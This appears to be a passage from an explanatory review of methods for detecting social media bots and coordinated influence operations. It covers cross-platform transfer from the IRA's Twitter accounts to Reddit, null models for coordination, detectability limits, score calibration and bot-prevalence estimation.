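Two of the three older methods did better on the botnet than on the state campaigns, many of which predate ChatGPT. The botnet's accounts often amplified each other's posts, which an outsider could see regardless of who or what wrote the text. The choice of ordinary accounts probably helped too. In the botnet test, they came from four unrelated datasets labelled between 2017 and 2019, so they would seldom have retweeted the same things. For the state campaigns, the ordinary accounts had discussed similar topics in the same period, which is much closer to the task a real analyst faces.

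The retweet method's scores also varied widely around their average of 0.53. It scored above 0.9 on four state campaigns and zero on nine. On another 15 it scored between 0.61 and 0.71, about the same as flagging every account on a balanced test (0.67).

The 0.88 in the last row of the table is the score for the researchers' own method. They tested each account after training on all the other accounts in the same test, so the detector had always seen the rest of the campaign. They also found that accounts in one campaign change their behaviour in similar ways, while campaigns differ from each other. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the method would detect a new campaign, as with a score from a random split.

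Some developers now try to detect AI-run accounts by their patterns of activity instead of their wording. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) assumes that accounts driven by language models post, repost or reply in more regular bursts than people do. A repetitive record of actions compresses to a smaller file than a varied one, so the detector uses the degree of compression as a feature. But this regularity depends on the particular software and may not last. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that the patterns of action of accounts in the ChatGPT botnet changed over time about as much as people's did. The accounts differed more clearly from people in their content, which changed more.

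Software can also adapt its behaviour to a detector while the detector is running. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Programs chose when the bots posted, liked and followed. These programs had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for spreading opinions and penalised them when a detector suspended an account. This deliberately changes the link between an account's behaviour and whether it is a bot, so an accuracy figure from before the bots adapted may no longer hold.

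Participants reported the accounts they suspected. Only 86 of the 225 participants were active, and their reports had an F1 of about 0.45, compared with 0.42 for reporting every account on the network. Combining the reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone.

### From Twitter to Reddit

In April 2018, Reddit listed 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the IRA, which gave researchers a rare chance to test detectors on one operation across two platforms. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, recovered the activity of 146 of these accounts, 96 of which had enough activity to use. They trained models on the IRA's Twitter accounts, without any labels from Reddit, and used them to rank the 96 against ordinary Reddit accounts with a similar volume of activity.

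Their main model used the hours at which an account was active, its weekly schedule, its pace, and its mix of posts, replies and reposts, but not what it wrote. For the models based on timing and actions, the table gives the better result from two learning algorithms.

| What the model used | AUC on Reddit |
|---|---|
| All timing and action features | 0.94 |
| Hours of activity only | 0.92 |
| Text, best of three content models | 0.81 |
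| Text, reconstruction of Alizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.74 |
| Pace only | 0.72 |

The main model and the best content model each scored about 0.99 or higher within Twitter. When applied to Reddit, the content model's score fell far more than the main model's, because the operation wrote for each audience separately. On Reddit it posted most often in a forum for jokes, and its most successful account there gained its following with jokes, memes and partisan posts.

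Posting hours carried over between platforms because they depended on the staff rather than the audience. IRA accounts were busiest during Moscow office hours on both platforms, while ordinary accounts followed most users' daily cycles. A model of posting hours trained on accounts run from Iran, where the working day overlaps with Moscow's, also ranked the Reddit accounts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.88. One trained on Venezuelan accounts scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

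So the ability that transferred was recognizing a working day in a certain part of the world. The ordinary Twitter accounts came from a mostly Western, English-speaking sample, so the same model might do much worse at distinguishing the IRA from Russians who use social media at work. An operation's hours also change over time. In Twitter's archive of Chinese accounts, the share of activity that fell in an account's six busiest hours rose from 55% in the years up to 2017 to 99% in 2019.

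IRA accounts were more active than ordinary accounts on Twitter but less active on Reddit. A score that ranked accounts by posts per day therefore had an AUC of 0.125 on Reddit, meaning that it ranked the ordinary account above the IRA account in seven out of eight random pairs. The dataset sizes help to explain the reversal, since the Twitter data contain about 2,500 actions per IRA account and 117 per ordinary account, while the Reddit data contain about 110 per IRA account and 6,200 per ordinary account. High volume distinguished IRA accounts only from the particular ordinary users in the Twitter sample. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.875 on Reddit, but researchers would need Reddit labels to know that it should be reversed.

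A single high AUC can be misleading. The mix of posts, replies and reposts alone had an AUC of 0.95 on Reddit, better than the full model. The IRA's Reddit accounts mostly submitted posts, while the ordinary ones mostly commented, and models trained on three of the Twitter operations happened to rank submitters higher. A model trained on the Chinese operation ranked them lower and had an AUC of 0.06 on the same accounts.

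Even the good rankings lacked a usable threshold. Tian and Rizoiu found that a cutoff chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts. A flag at that false positive rate is almost no evidence, since it multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operation by at most 1.01.

They also applied a Reddit cutoff to Telegram channels. It flagged 67% of 91 verified channels and 43.5% of 23 channels linked to Iranian media by the sources they shared. Nobody has labelled these channels, so some of the flags may be correct. But verified channels often belong to organisations that keep office hours, and the model was designed to detect office-hours activity.

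The evidence supports using some signals, mainly posting hours, to rank accounts on a platform that was not in the training data. So far, that evidence comes from 96 accounts in one operation, all of which Reddit had already identified. There is no comparable evidence for applying a threshold set on one platform to another.

Analysts have to set a new threshold using data from the new platform, but they don't need any known operation accounts to do it. They can score a sample of the platform's ordinary accounts and put the threshold just above the scores of 95% or 99% of them. The sample should include people who might be mistaken for operatives. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends users who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination.

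Setting the threshold on ordinary accounts fixes the false positive rate but not the sensitivity. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, the full model caught 68% of the IRA accounts with one learning algorithm and 43% with the other. With it set to flag 1%, a model that used only hours and weekly schedule caught 9% and 47%. Tian and Rizoiu could calculate these figures because Reddit had published its list of IRA accounts. On a platform that has published no such list, an analyst could set the same thresholds but could not directly measure how many operation accounts the model misses.

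## Chance similarity and the detection of coordinated groups

Testing an account classifier requires labels, because nobody can calculate in advance what a human's profile should look like. Coordination detectors are a partial exception, because researchers can estimate how similar independent accounts would be by chance. A null model describes this chance similarity statistically. Researchers use it to calculate a p-value for a pair of accounts, which is the probability that independent accounts would look at least as similar as that pair.

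If the null model is right, a rule that flags every pair of accounts with a p-value below 0.001 will flag about one independent pair in 1,000. Researchers can know this without labelling any accounts. They still need known cases to find out how many coordinated accounts the rule misses, and the null model may be wrong.

### How to build a null model

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that works for retweets, hashtags and links, one at a time.

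1. List every use of a hashtag as a row with two columns, the account and the hashtag. An account that used a hashtag three times has three rows.
2. Give each hashtag a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the hashtag. Among 2,000 accounts, a hashtag that ten of them used has a weight of 5.3, and one that 1,000 of them used has a weight of 1.1.
3. Multiply each account's number of uses of each hashtag by the weight, and compare the results for two accounts. Their similarity runs from 0 to 1, as in the White Helmets study.
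4. Shuffle the hashtag column and leave the account column alone. Every account keeps its number of uses and every hashtag keeps its popularity, but it is now random which account used which hashtag.
5. Calculate the similarity again. Repeat this B times and count the number of repetitions, r, in which the similarity was at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (1 + r) / (1 + B).

Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of repetitions could justify. Shuffling the whole table for every repetition would take too long, so Silva and colleagues used an approximation. For each pair of accounts, they simulated two accounts with the same numbers of hashtag uses as the real ones, drawing hashtags at random in proportion to their popularity. They repeated this 100,000 times, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.00001.

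### The same similarity can mean opposite things

Busy accounts look alike by chance. Suppose there are 100 equally popular hashtags. Two accounts that each pick ten at random will share one on average, a similarity of about 0.1. If each picks 50, they will share 25 on average, a similarity of about 0.5, even though they still choose independently.

Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts in a Cuban operation that each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair. Independent accounts with as many hashtags as the more active pair would usually be even more similar. In this dataset, the typical chance similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 at 500.

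A detector that flags every pair above 0.7 would flag both pairs, and many of the other pairs it flagged would be busy accounts with nothing else in common. Fixed thresholds are still much more common than statistical tests in the studies Mannocci and colleagues surveyed.

### From pairs to accounts

Even a correct null model produces many small p-values when there are many pairs to test. The Cuban dataset has 1,933 accounts with enough activity to analyse, which form about 1.9 million pairs. If all the pairs were independent, about 1,900 would have a p-value below 0.001. If 100 pairs were coordinated and all had p-values that low, only about 5% of the pairs below the threshold would be coordinated. A p-value of 0.001 therefore does not mean a 99.9% chance of coordination, because that chance also depends on how common coordination is among the pairs tested.

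Silva and colleagues used the p-values only to rank accounts and did not correct for the number of tests. They compared eight ranking methods. The one that did best on average multiplied a pair's p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results for all of an account's partners. With this method, several pieces of weak evidence can together rank an account highly. Three p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.001, whereas taking the smallest would give 0.1. But the product is not a p-value. Three independent tests would by chance give a product of 0.001 or less about 3% of the time, and tests on the same two accounts are rarely independent.

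Tests of the rankings compared accounts from nine operations in Twitter's archives with control accounts, which had discussed similar topics and were presumed to be ordinary. The table shows the results for the best method.

| Operation | Operation accounts | Operation accounts with enough activity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 | 0.93 |
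| United Arab Emirates | 3,658 | 2,822 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 0.34 |

The mean AUC was about 0.75, but individual results ranged from perfect ranking to worse than guessing. On Iran 6, six of the eight methods had an AUC below 0.5, so they usually ranked control accounts as more coordinated than the operation's accounts. The operation may have avoided the three behaviours that the method measures. The control accounts may also have shared interests, or some may really have been coordinated. The null model preserves activity and popularity but not topics, so two devoted fans of the same football club can get a very small p-value without coordinating.

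These figures cover only accounts with enough activity to analyse. About half of the operation accounts had enough, but only 3.5% of the control accounts did. For Iran 4, the AUC covers 9% of the operation's accounts and provides no evidence about the rest.

### Choosing a time window

The shuffling procedure ignores time, so two accounts that used a hashtag a year apart look as similar as two that used it a minute apart. Many other detectors count two actions as a match only if they fall within the same time window. The windows in Mannocci and colleagues' survey range from one second to a week.

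In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven time windows, from ten seconds to one day, on 14 operations. They linked accounts that had reposted the same post within a window, then divided the network into densely connected groups. The best window depended on the operation's rhythm. In an operation from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and in another from Ghana and Nigeria, groups made up mostly of operation accounts appeared in more than 80% of windows even when the windows were short. In an Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan operations, such groups almost never appeared in short windows.

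Longer windows revealed slower operations, but they also connected operation accounts to ordinary users who had reposted the same popular posts. For one Chinese operation, the average number of groups per window rose from 3 with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows. Letting consecutive windows overlap made little difference, possibly because the procedure already merged each window with the next.

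The high precision for short windows overstates how precise the method would be in practice, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated it only from windows in which operation accounts were the majority of at least one group. An analyst without labels would also have to deal with windows in which every group consisted of ordinary users, and would not know which windows those were.

### How group size, population and signal limit detection

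In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) take each item that two accounts both used and measure the average gap between one account's use and the other's next use. This avoids having to choose a time window. They then randomly redraw the times of use 100 times and count how often the average gap is at least as short as the real one, which gives a p-value for that item. They use Fisher's method to combine the p-values for all the items that the pair shares.

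Each pair of accounts has a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. The score averages 0 for independent pairs, and is 2.0 for a p-value of 0.05 and 3.6 for 0.01. The scores form a grid with a row and a column for every account. If some of the accounts coordinate, the squares where their rows and columns meet have higher scores than the rest. Detecting the group means finding these squares without knowing which accounts belong to it.

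Statisticians had already studied this problem, and the answer depends on three quantities.

- Group size matters because a larger group has many more pairs. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs and a group of 500 has 124,750, so a small rise in each score adds up.
- Population size matters because a larger crowd contains more sets of accounts that look alike by luck.
- Signal strength is the average score of the pairs inside the group.

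Iannucci and colleagues use these quantities to sort cases into three classes. A case is impossible if no test, however slow, can reliably detect a group, meaning that the chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 34% for any test. A case is easy if one of two fast tests can detect the group. The cases in between are hard, because the fast tests fail and searching every possible group would take far too long.

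A case with n accounts and a group of k is easy if the signal is at least the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)). The table applies these formulas to three examples.

| Accounts | Group | Impossible below a signal of | Easy from a signal of | P-value of a pair with the "easy" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.56 | 6.5 | 0.0006 |
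| 10,000 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

In the last row, a typical pair's p-value is too high for the pair to stand out, yet the group is easy to detect because so many pairs deviate in the same direction. Detecting a group of 50 among 100,000 accounts requires strong evidence from nearly every pair. Narrowing the population before the test can therefore help a great deal, provided that the operation is still in it.

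These limits concern whether a group is present at all. Naming its members is at least as difficult.

Combining several kinds of action should also help. If a group coordinated equally in seven independent kinds, the signal needed in each to detect it would fall by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The real gain was smaller because the average pair had enough in common for a test in only 1.34 of the seven kinds, and different parts of an operation used different kinds. Pooling made an operation easy to detect only if it was already easy to detect in at least one kind of action.

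### Four versions of chance

How strongly a similarity between two accounts suggests coordination depends on the null model used to estimate what would occur by chance. Suppose both accounts post at nine in the morning. This is surprising if the null model spreads their posts evenly over the day, but not if it accounts for both usually posting at that hour.

Iannucci and colleagues tested four null models on 26 operations. They looked at seven kinds of action (hashtags, links, mentions, replies to a post, replies to an account, reposts of a post and reposts from an account) and a pooled version, which gave them 199 cases. Every null model keeps the items each account used and redraws only the times. The table lists the null models from the crudest to the most detailed. The scores come from the pooled version, and the F1 figures come from single kinds of action.

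| What the null model keeps | Easy cases | Score of control pairs | Score of operation pairs | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The period in which that kind of action occurs | 84% | 0.215 | 5.78 | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.114 | 4.04 | 0.40 |
| Each account's active days and usual hours | 54% | 0.012 | 1.13 | 0.24 |
| The times at which each item spread | 36% | 0.006 | 1.10 | 0.18 |

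The share of easy cases fell from 84% to 36%, although the operations and accounts stayed the same. For single kinds of action, the four null models assigned a case to the same class only 22% of the time.

The most detailed null model cannot detect coordination on an item that only two accounts used, once each. It redraws an account's time from the times at which anyone used the item, so the redrawn gap between the two accounts is either the real gap or zero. Because the redrawn gap is never longer than the real one, the p-value is always 1. Many posts and links in the data have only two users, which helps explain why the null model measured no signal in half of the cases.

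The classes also depend on labels, because Iannucci and colleagues measured the signal from accounts that Twitter had already attributed to the operation. An analyst studying a new discussion would know the population's size but not the group's size or signal, so if they found no group, they couldn't tell whether one existed.

### Dense groups appear almost everywhere

A common way to look for coordination is to search the network for its densest group. Iannucci and colleagues did this in all 199 cases, then shuffled the scores among the pairs and searched again to see how dense a group would form by chance. Depending on the null model, the real group was significantly denser in 91% to 96% of cases. But it contained significantly more operation accounts than a random group of the same size in only 42% to 72% of cases.

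Across the four null models, 81 results fell in the impossible class, where the operation could not be detected according to the theory. The search still found a significantly dense group in 77 of them, but only 19 of these groups had more operation accounts than chance would explain.

The densest group of accounts was often not the operation. When the researchers pooled all types of action and used their best search method, the groups it found had a median precision between 0.04 and 0.22, and most of their members were control accounts. The typical group's average score was 1.5 to 3.8 times the operation's. People who follow the same events at the same hours can easily form such groups, and density does not show that they are ordinary users.

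Popular methods that divide a whole network into groups have a more basic problem, because they return groups whatever the data look like. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that their own detector assigns genuine accounts to groups even when the accounts' similarity is low and due to chance.

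### Why the crudest null models did best

A good null model should give control pairs an average score of 0. The two detailed models came close, while the two crude ones scored control pairs too high. Yet the crude models were better at recovering the operations, with median F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.36, compared with 0.24 and 0.18 for the detailed models. This is odd, since a less accurate description of ordinary behaviour should make unusual behaviour harder to recognise.

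Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that the benchmark data are responsible. The data come from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), for which Seckin, Pote and colleagues collected 303,000 control accounts across 26 operations. For each operation, they listed the hashtags its accounts had used each day and searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. They then downloaded up to 100 of each control account's posts from those dates.

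Operation accounts, by contrast, come with their full history, which can span years. Seckin and colleagues warn that this mismatch could affect detectors and suggest choosing operation and control accounts that were active over similar periods.

The mismatch in record length has a large effect on a null model that spreads an account's actions evenly over its own active period. Suppose two accounts use the same hashtag two hours apart. With 1,000 days of data on both accounts, random times would fall within two hours of each other about once in 6,000 tries. With one day of data, they would be that close about 16% of the time. The same behaviour therefore looks much more suspicious in the operation's pair than in the control pair, and the null model may be separating long records from short ones.

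Another possible cause is that the archives lack operations that hide their timing better. Improved control accounts would not remove that problem.

The control accounts have other weaknesses. Selecting accounts by popular hashtags favours very active users. A search for a hashtag such as #crypto can also bring in coordinated spammers, who then count as ordinary accounts. The controls used only 31% of the typical operation's hashtags and were active on 44% of its dates.

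Silva and colleagues, Panayiotou and colleagues and both papers led by Iannucci all used these datasets. A flaw in the data could affect all four results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four tests on separate data would be. The published scores also benefited from label information that an analyst in the field would not have. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä told their search method how many operation accounts to look for, and Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues scored whichever group best matched the operation.

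### Did states cooperate?

Control accounts are imperfect, but they can change a conclusion. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter's archives and reported intentional, strategic interaction among the operations of 13 states. Its examples included Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) repeated the inquiry in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* with Seckin and colleagues' control accounts. They looked at retweets and replies between accounts from different operations, and at five kinds of similarity, including shared links and retweets within ten seconds of the original post. When they added up the interactions, some pairs of states stood out. For example, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, whose operations they treated as one, seemed connected to Qatar.

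They then compared the operations' accounts with control accounts for the same pair of states. For retweets and replies, they scored each account by multiplying the share of its activity that went to the other state's accounts by the number of those interactions per original post from the other state. The score allows for busy accounts interacting with many people. They used a statistical test to check whether the operations' scores were generally higher than the controls'.

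None of the 197 comparisons was significant. The apparent connection between Qatar and the Egyptian and Emirati operation had a p-value of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Raw interactions therefore do not support the original inference, because people who discuss the same subjects also interact across borders.

However, the result does not show that the states acted separately. The test compares whole sets of accounts, so it could miss a few cooperating accounts among thousands. Some operations were also tiny, with 29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh. If operations and controls had behaved alike, about ten of the 197 comparisons should have had a p-value below 0.05 by chance. None did, which suggests that the controls were often more connected than the operations, perhaps because the hashtag search favoured very active users. A comparison with such controls could miss some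 real cooperation.

### What a small p-value is evidence of

A small p-value is evidence that two accounts did not act independently in the way the null model describes, but not of how they came to be connected. One person may run both accounts, an employer may give two people the same script, two activists may openly agree to post together, or two strangers may follow the same journalist. All four pairs can have the same p-value. A more detailed null model can allow for the shared journalist, but no null model can separate the activists from the employees, because both pairs coordinate. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues leave it to a human analyst to distinguish malicious groups from grassroots ones.

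A p-value also does not measure how strong a connection is. Suppose that ordinary users direct 5% of their reposts at a certain group. An account that directs 6% of its 10,000 reposts there has a p-value below 0.00001, although its behaviour is almost normal. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese part of X, guards against this. It counts an account as an amplifier of coordinated accounts only if the account reposts them more often than chance would explain and also directs most of its reposts at them.

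Their study also shows that coordinated accounts need not be part of an influence operation. They classified 734,173 accounts as coordinated because at least half of each account's posts were texts that several accounts had posted and at least one had posted more than once. X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. Most of the coordinated accounts were almost certainly not independent. Yet their content was overwhelmingly non-political, so if a detector of influence operations had flagged them all for being coordinated, nearly all would have been false positives.

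## Calibrated scores and estimates of prevalence

People want probabilities both to judge single accounts and to estimate how common bots are. A high Botometer score doesn't give the probability that an account is a bot, and the same is true of a small p-value and the probability that two accounts coordinate. A detector's scores can serve as probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the accounts scored 0.8 are positive.

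### Calibration, ranking and accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and detector A scores every bot 0.6 and every human 0.4. It ranks every bot above every human, and with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies every account correctly. But its scores are poor probabilities, because all the accounts at 0.6 are bots and none of those at 0.4 are. Averaging the scores to estimate the share of bots gives 42% instead of 10%.

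Detector B gives every account a score of 0.1. It is perfectly calibrated because 10% of the accounts are bots, but it cannot distinguish bots from other accounts.

A reliability diagram shows how well a detector is calibrated. The analyst sorts accounts into bins by score and plots each bin's share of positives against its average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The scores overstate the probability where points fall below the diagonal and understate it where they fall above.

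Two common measures reduce calibration to a single number, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a bin's score and its share of bots, weighted by the number of accounts in the bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each account's score and its status (1 for a bot, 0 for a human).

| Detector | Score for bots | Score for humans | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
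|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ECE does not measure ranking, so B gets a perfect value. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but B still scores better than A. The Brier score also depends heavily on prevalence. A detector like B, which gives every account the true prevalence π as its score, has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.09 here but would be 0.01 if 1% of accounts were bots. Comparing Brier scores from different populations is therefore misleading.

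A's calibration is easy to fix with labelled accounts. Platt scaling uses them to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. The curve normally preserves the order of the accounts, so the AUC stays the same.

### One population, one set of labels

A detector is calibrated only for a particular population. Wu and Resnick (2024) showed this in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* with the Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. They took about 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and had five crowd workers judge every comment. The software overstated toxicity on all three platforms, since fewer than half of the comments it scored 0.5 were toxic according to a majority of the workers. But the relationship between score and toxicity differed by platform, and a comment scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

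Calibration can also become outdated when a classifier changes. In May 2022, the software began giving many comments much lower scores than before, so a conversion curve fitted before the change no longer applied. Bot detectors have the same weakness, because a new version can change what a score of 0.5 means even for the same accounts.

Prevalence estimates from calibrated scores depend on the labels as well as the population. In the earlier example with 1% bots and imperfect labels, 5,850 of 100,000 accounts were labeled "bot", although only 1,000 were bots. Scores perfectly calibrated to those labels would average 5.85%, nearly six times the true share. Their ECE would still be zero, because ECE measures agreement with the labels.

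### Botometer's complete automation probability

Because many users read Botometer's raw score as a probability, later versions displayed it on a scale from zero to five. The third version also introduced Platt scaling to convert scores into probabilities, but according to Yang and colleagues, these reflected the training data and could not account for how rare bots were among Twitter users in general.

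Botometer's developers therefore added a second number, the complete automation probability. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(bot | S) = π × P(S | bot) / [π × P(S | bot) + (1 − π) × P(S | human)]

Here S is the account's score, P(S | bot) is how common that score is among bots, and P(S | human) is how common it is among humans. The developers estimated both from the training accounts and smoothed them into curves. They used 0.15 for the prevalence, π.

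Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among humans. The formula assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, so it gives a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.85), or 41%. If only 1% of the accounts under study were bots, the correct probability would be about 4%, and the published one would be about ten times too high. The complete automation probability therefore improves on the raw score only for a population in which about 15% of accounts are bots and both bots and humans score much as they did in the training data.

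### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

An analyst who knows the prevalence in the new population can correct a calibrated score without retraining the detector. The derivation is easiest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p). Let L be the number of times more common a score is among bots than among humans. Bayes' rule then becomes:

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

Write this equation once for the old prevalence, π₀, and once for the new one, π₁. If L is the same in both populations, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

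new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.8 means the odds that an account is a bot are 4 to 1. If half the accounts used to calibrate the detector were bots, the starting odds were 1. At a prevalence of 5%, the starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. The new odds for the account are 4 × 0.053, or 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17.

| Score calibrated at 50% bots | At 15% bots | At 5% bots | At 1% bots |
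|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Developers often train and test classifiers on balanced datasets, so the scores can look far more conclusive than they are. When 1% of accounts are bots, an account scored 0.99 by a classifier calibrated on balanced data is as likely to be a human as a bot.

The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and that bots and humans each score as they did before. It fails when the accounts are different. Suppose that humans in the new population rarely post, and that they receive a score of 0.8 twice as often as humans in the old one. L falls from 4 to 2, and at 5% prevalence the probability that an account with this score is a bot is about 10% instead of 17%. The correction also fails if the detector tends to miss the new bots.

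Wu and Resnick contrast this assumption with another, that the calibration curve is stable. In that case, a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% probability in both populations, and a lower prevalence means that fewer accounts receive high scores. Correcting the score would then introduce an error.

Which assumption is more plausible depends partly on what causes what. If the label records whether software runs an account, the account's status influences its behaviour, which determines its score. The distribution of scores within each group, bots and humans, may then carry over to a new population. If the label records what an annotator concluded from a profile, the profile determines the label, and a stable calibration curve is more plausible. The curve can still shift, because different profiles can receive the same score and the mix of those profiles may change in the new population.

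### What a recent detector reports

The clearest recent figures on calibration come from Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*. Their detector has separate models for an account's text, profile, behaviour and links to other accounts. A score of 0.7 from one model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, so they applied Platt scaling to each model's scores before taking a weighted average. They chose the weights and the threshold on accounts set aside for that purpose, then tested on other accounts from TwiBot-22, the dataset of a million accounts whose labels derive from 17 people.

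| Weighted average of four models | AUC | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Calibration made the probabilities much better and barely changed the ranking. The raw scores had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a detector that scores every account 0.5. Calibration also changed the chosen threshold substantially. In a separate comparison, fixing the threshold at the conventional 0.5 reduced F1 from 0.59 to 0.44 on the same calibrated scores.

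An ECE of 0.09 still means that the stated probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average. The detector's accuracy of 72% and F1 of 0.60 imply that correctly flagged bots alone made up about 20% of the test accounts, while only 14% of all accounts in TwiBot-22 are labeled as bots. If the accounts used for calibration resembled the whole dataset, the scores would have been too low for the test accounts, which could explain part of the remaining error.

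The 0.09 also measures agreement with TwiBot-22's labels. Qian and colleagues leave open whether the threshold would work on other datasets and periods, and list this as future work.

### Why counting flags misleads

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to run a detector and report the share of accounts it flags. That share, q, consists of correctly flagged bots and wrongly flagged humans:

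q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

A bot detector flags the right number of accounts only if the number of bots it misses equals the number of humans it wrongly flags. For a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, this happens when exactly 20% of accounts are bots. If 1% are bots, it flags 5.8% of accounts, and if half are bots, it flags 42.5%.

Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the Twitter debate about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers examined 500 randomly chosen accounts by hand and found no bots, but Botometer had flagged 29 of them, or 5.8%. Many of the flagged accounts belonged to very active people. If the manual labels were right, every flag was a false positive, and counting flags would have given a bot prevalence of 5.8% in a sample that had no bots.

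### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur if there were no bots. The denominator allows for the bots the detector misses. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 12% of accounts.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
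|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.85 | −4.6% |

Lowering specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the estimate by more than two thirds. Sensitivity matters less when bots are rare. With specificity at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 12.7% to 8.2%.

The detector's specificity is also an estimate. If an evaluator tests the detector on 200 known humans and it flags ten, the measured specificity is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 0.97. Over that range, the corrected prevalence varies from about 4% to 12%, before allowing for any other source of error.

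The last row shows a negative estimate, although true prevalence cannot be below zero. Sampling error can cause this, but a clearly negative estimate means that the assumed error rates do not apply to the accounts under study. Like the odds formula, the correction assumes that bots and humans in the new population score as those in the test did.

### Where the estimate of 9–15% came from

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the most quoted estimate of Twitter's bots. Varol and colleagues used an early version of Botometer to score about 14 million English-language accounts, each with at least 200 tweets in total and 90 in the preceding three months. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts and counted the accounts above it. A model trained on honeypot data put the share of bots at 9%, and one trained on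 newer, manually labelled accounts put it at up to 15%.

For the manual labels, the researchers drew 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range, and four volunteers helped judge them. The annotators agreed on 75% of the accounts that more than one of them judged, with a kappa of 0.41. On the labelled data, the researchers measured a false positive rate of 0.15 and a false negative rate of 0.11.

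Putting these rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of zero if the detector flagged 15% of accounts and −8% if it flagged 9%. These estimates don't show that Twitter had no bots. The labelled sample contained as many accounts from the difficult middle of the score range as from the bottom, where most ordinary accounts were, so the detector's error rates should be higher in the sample than in the full population.

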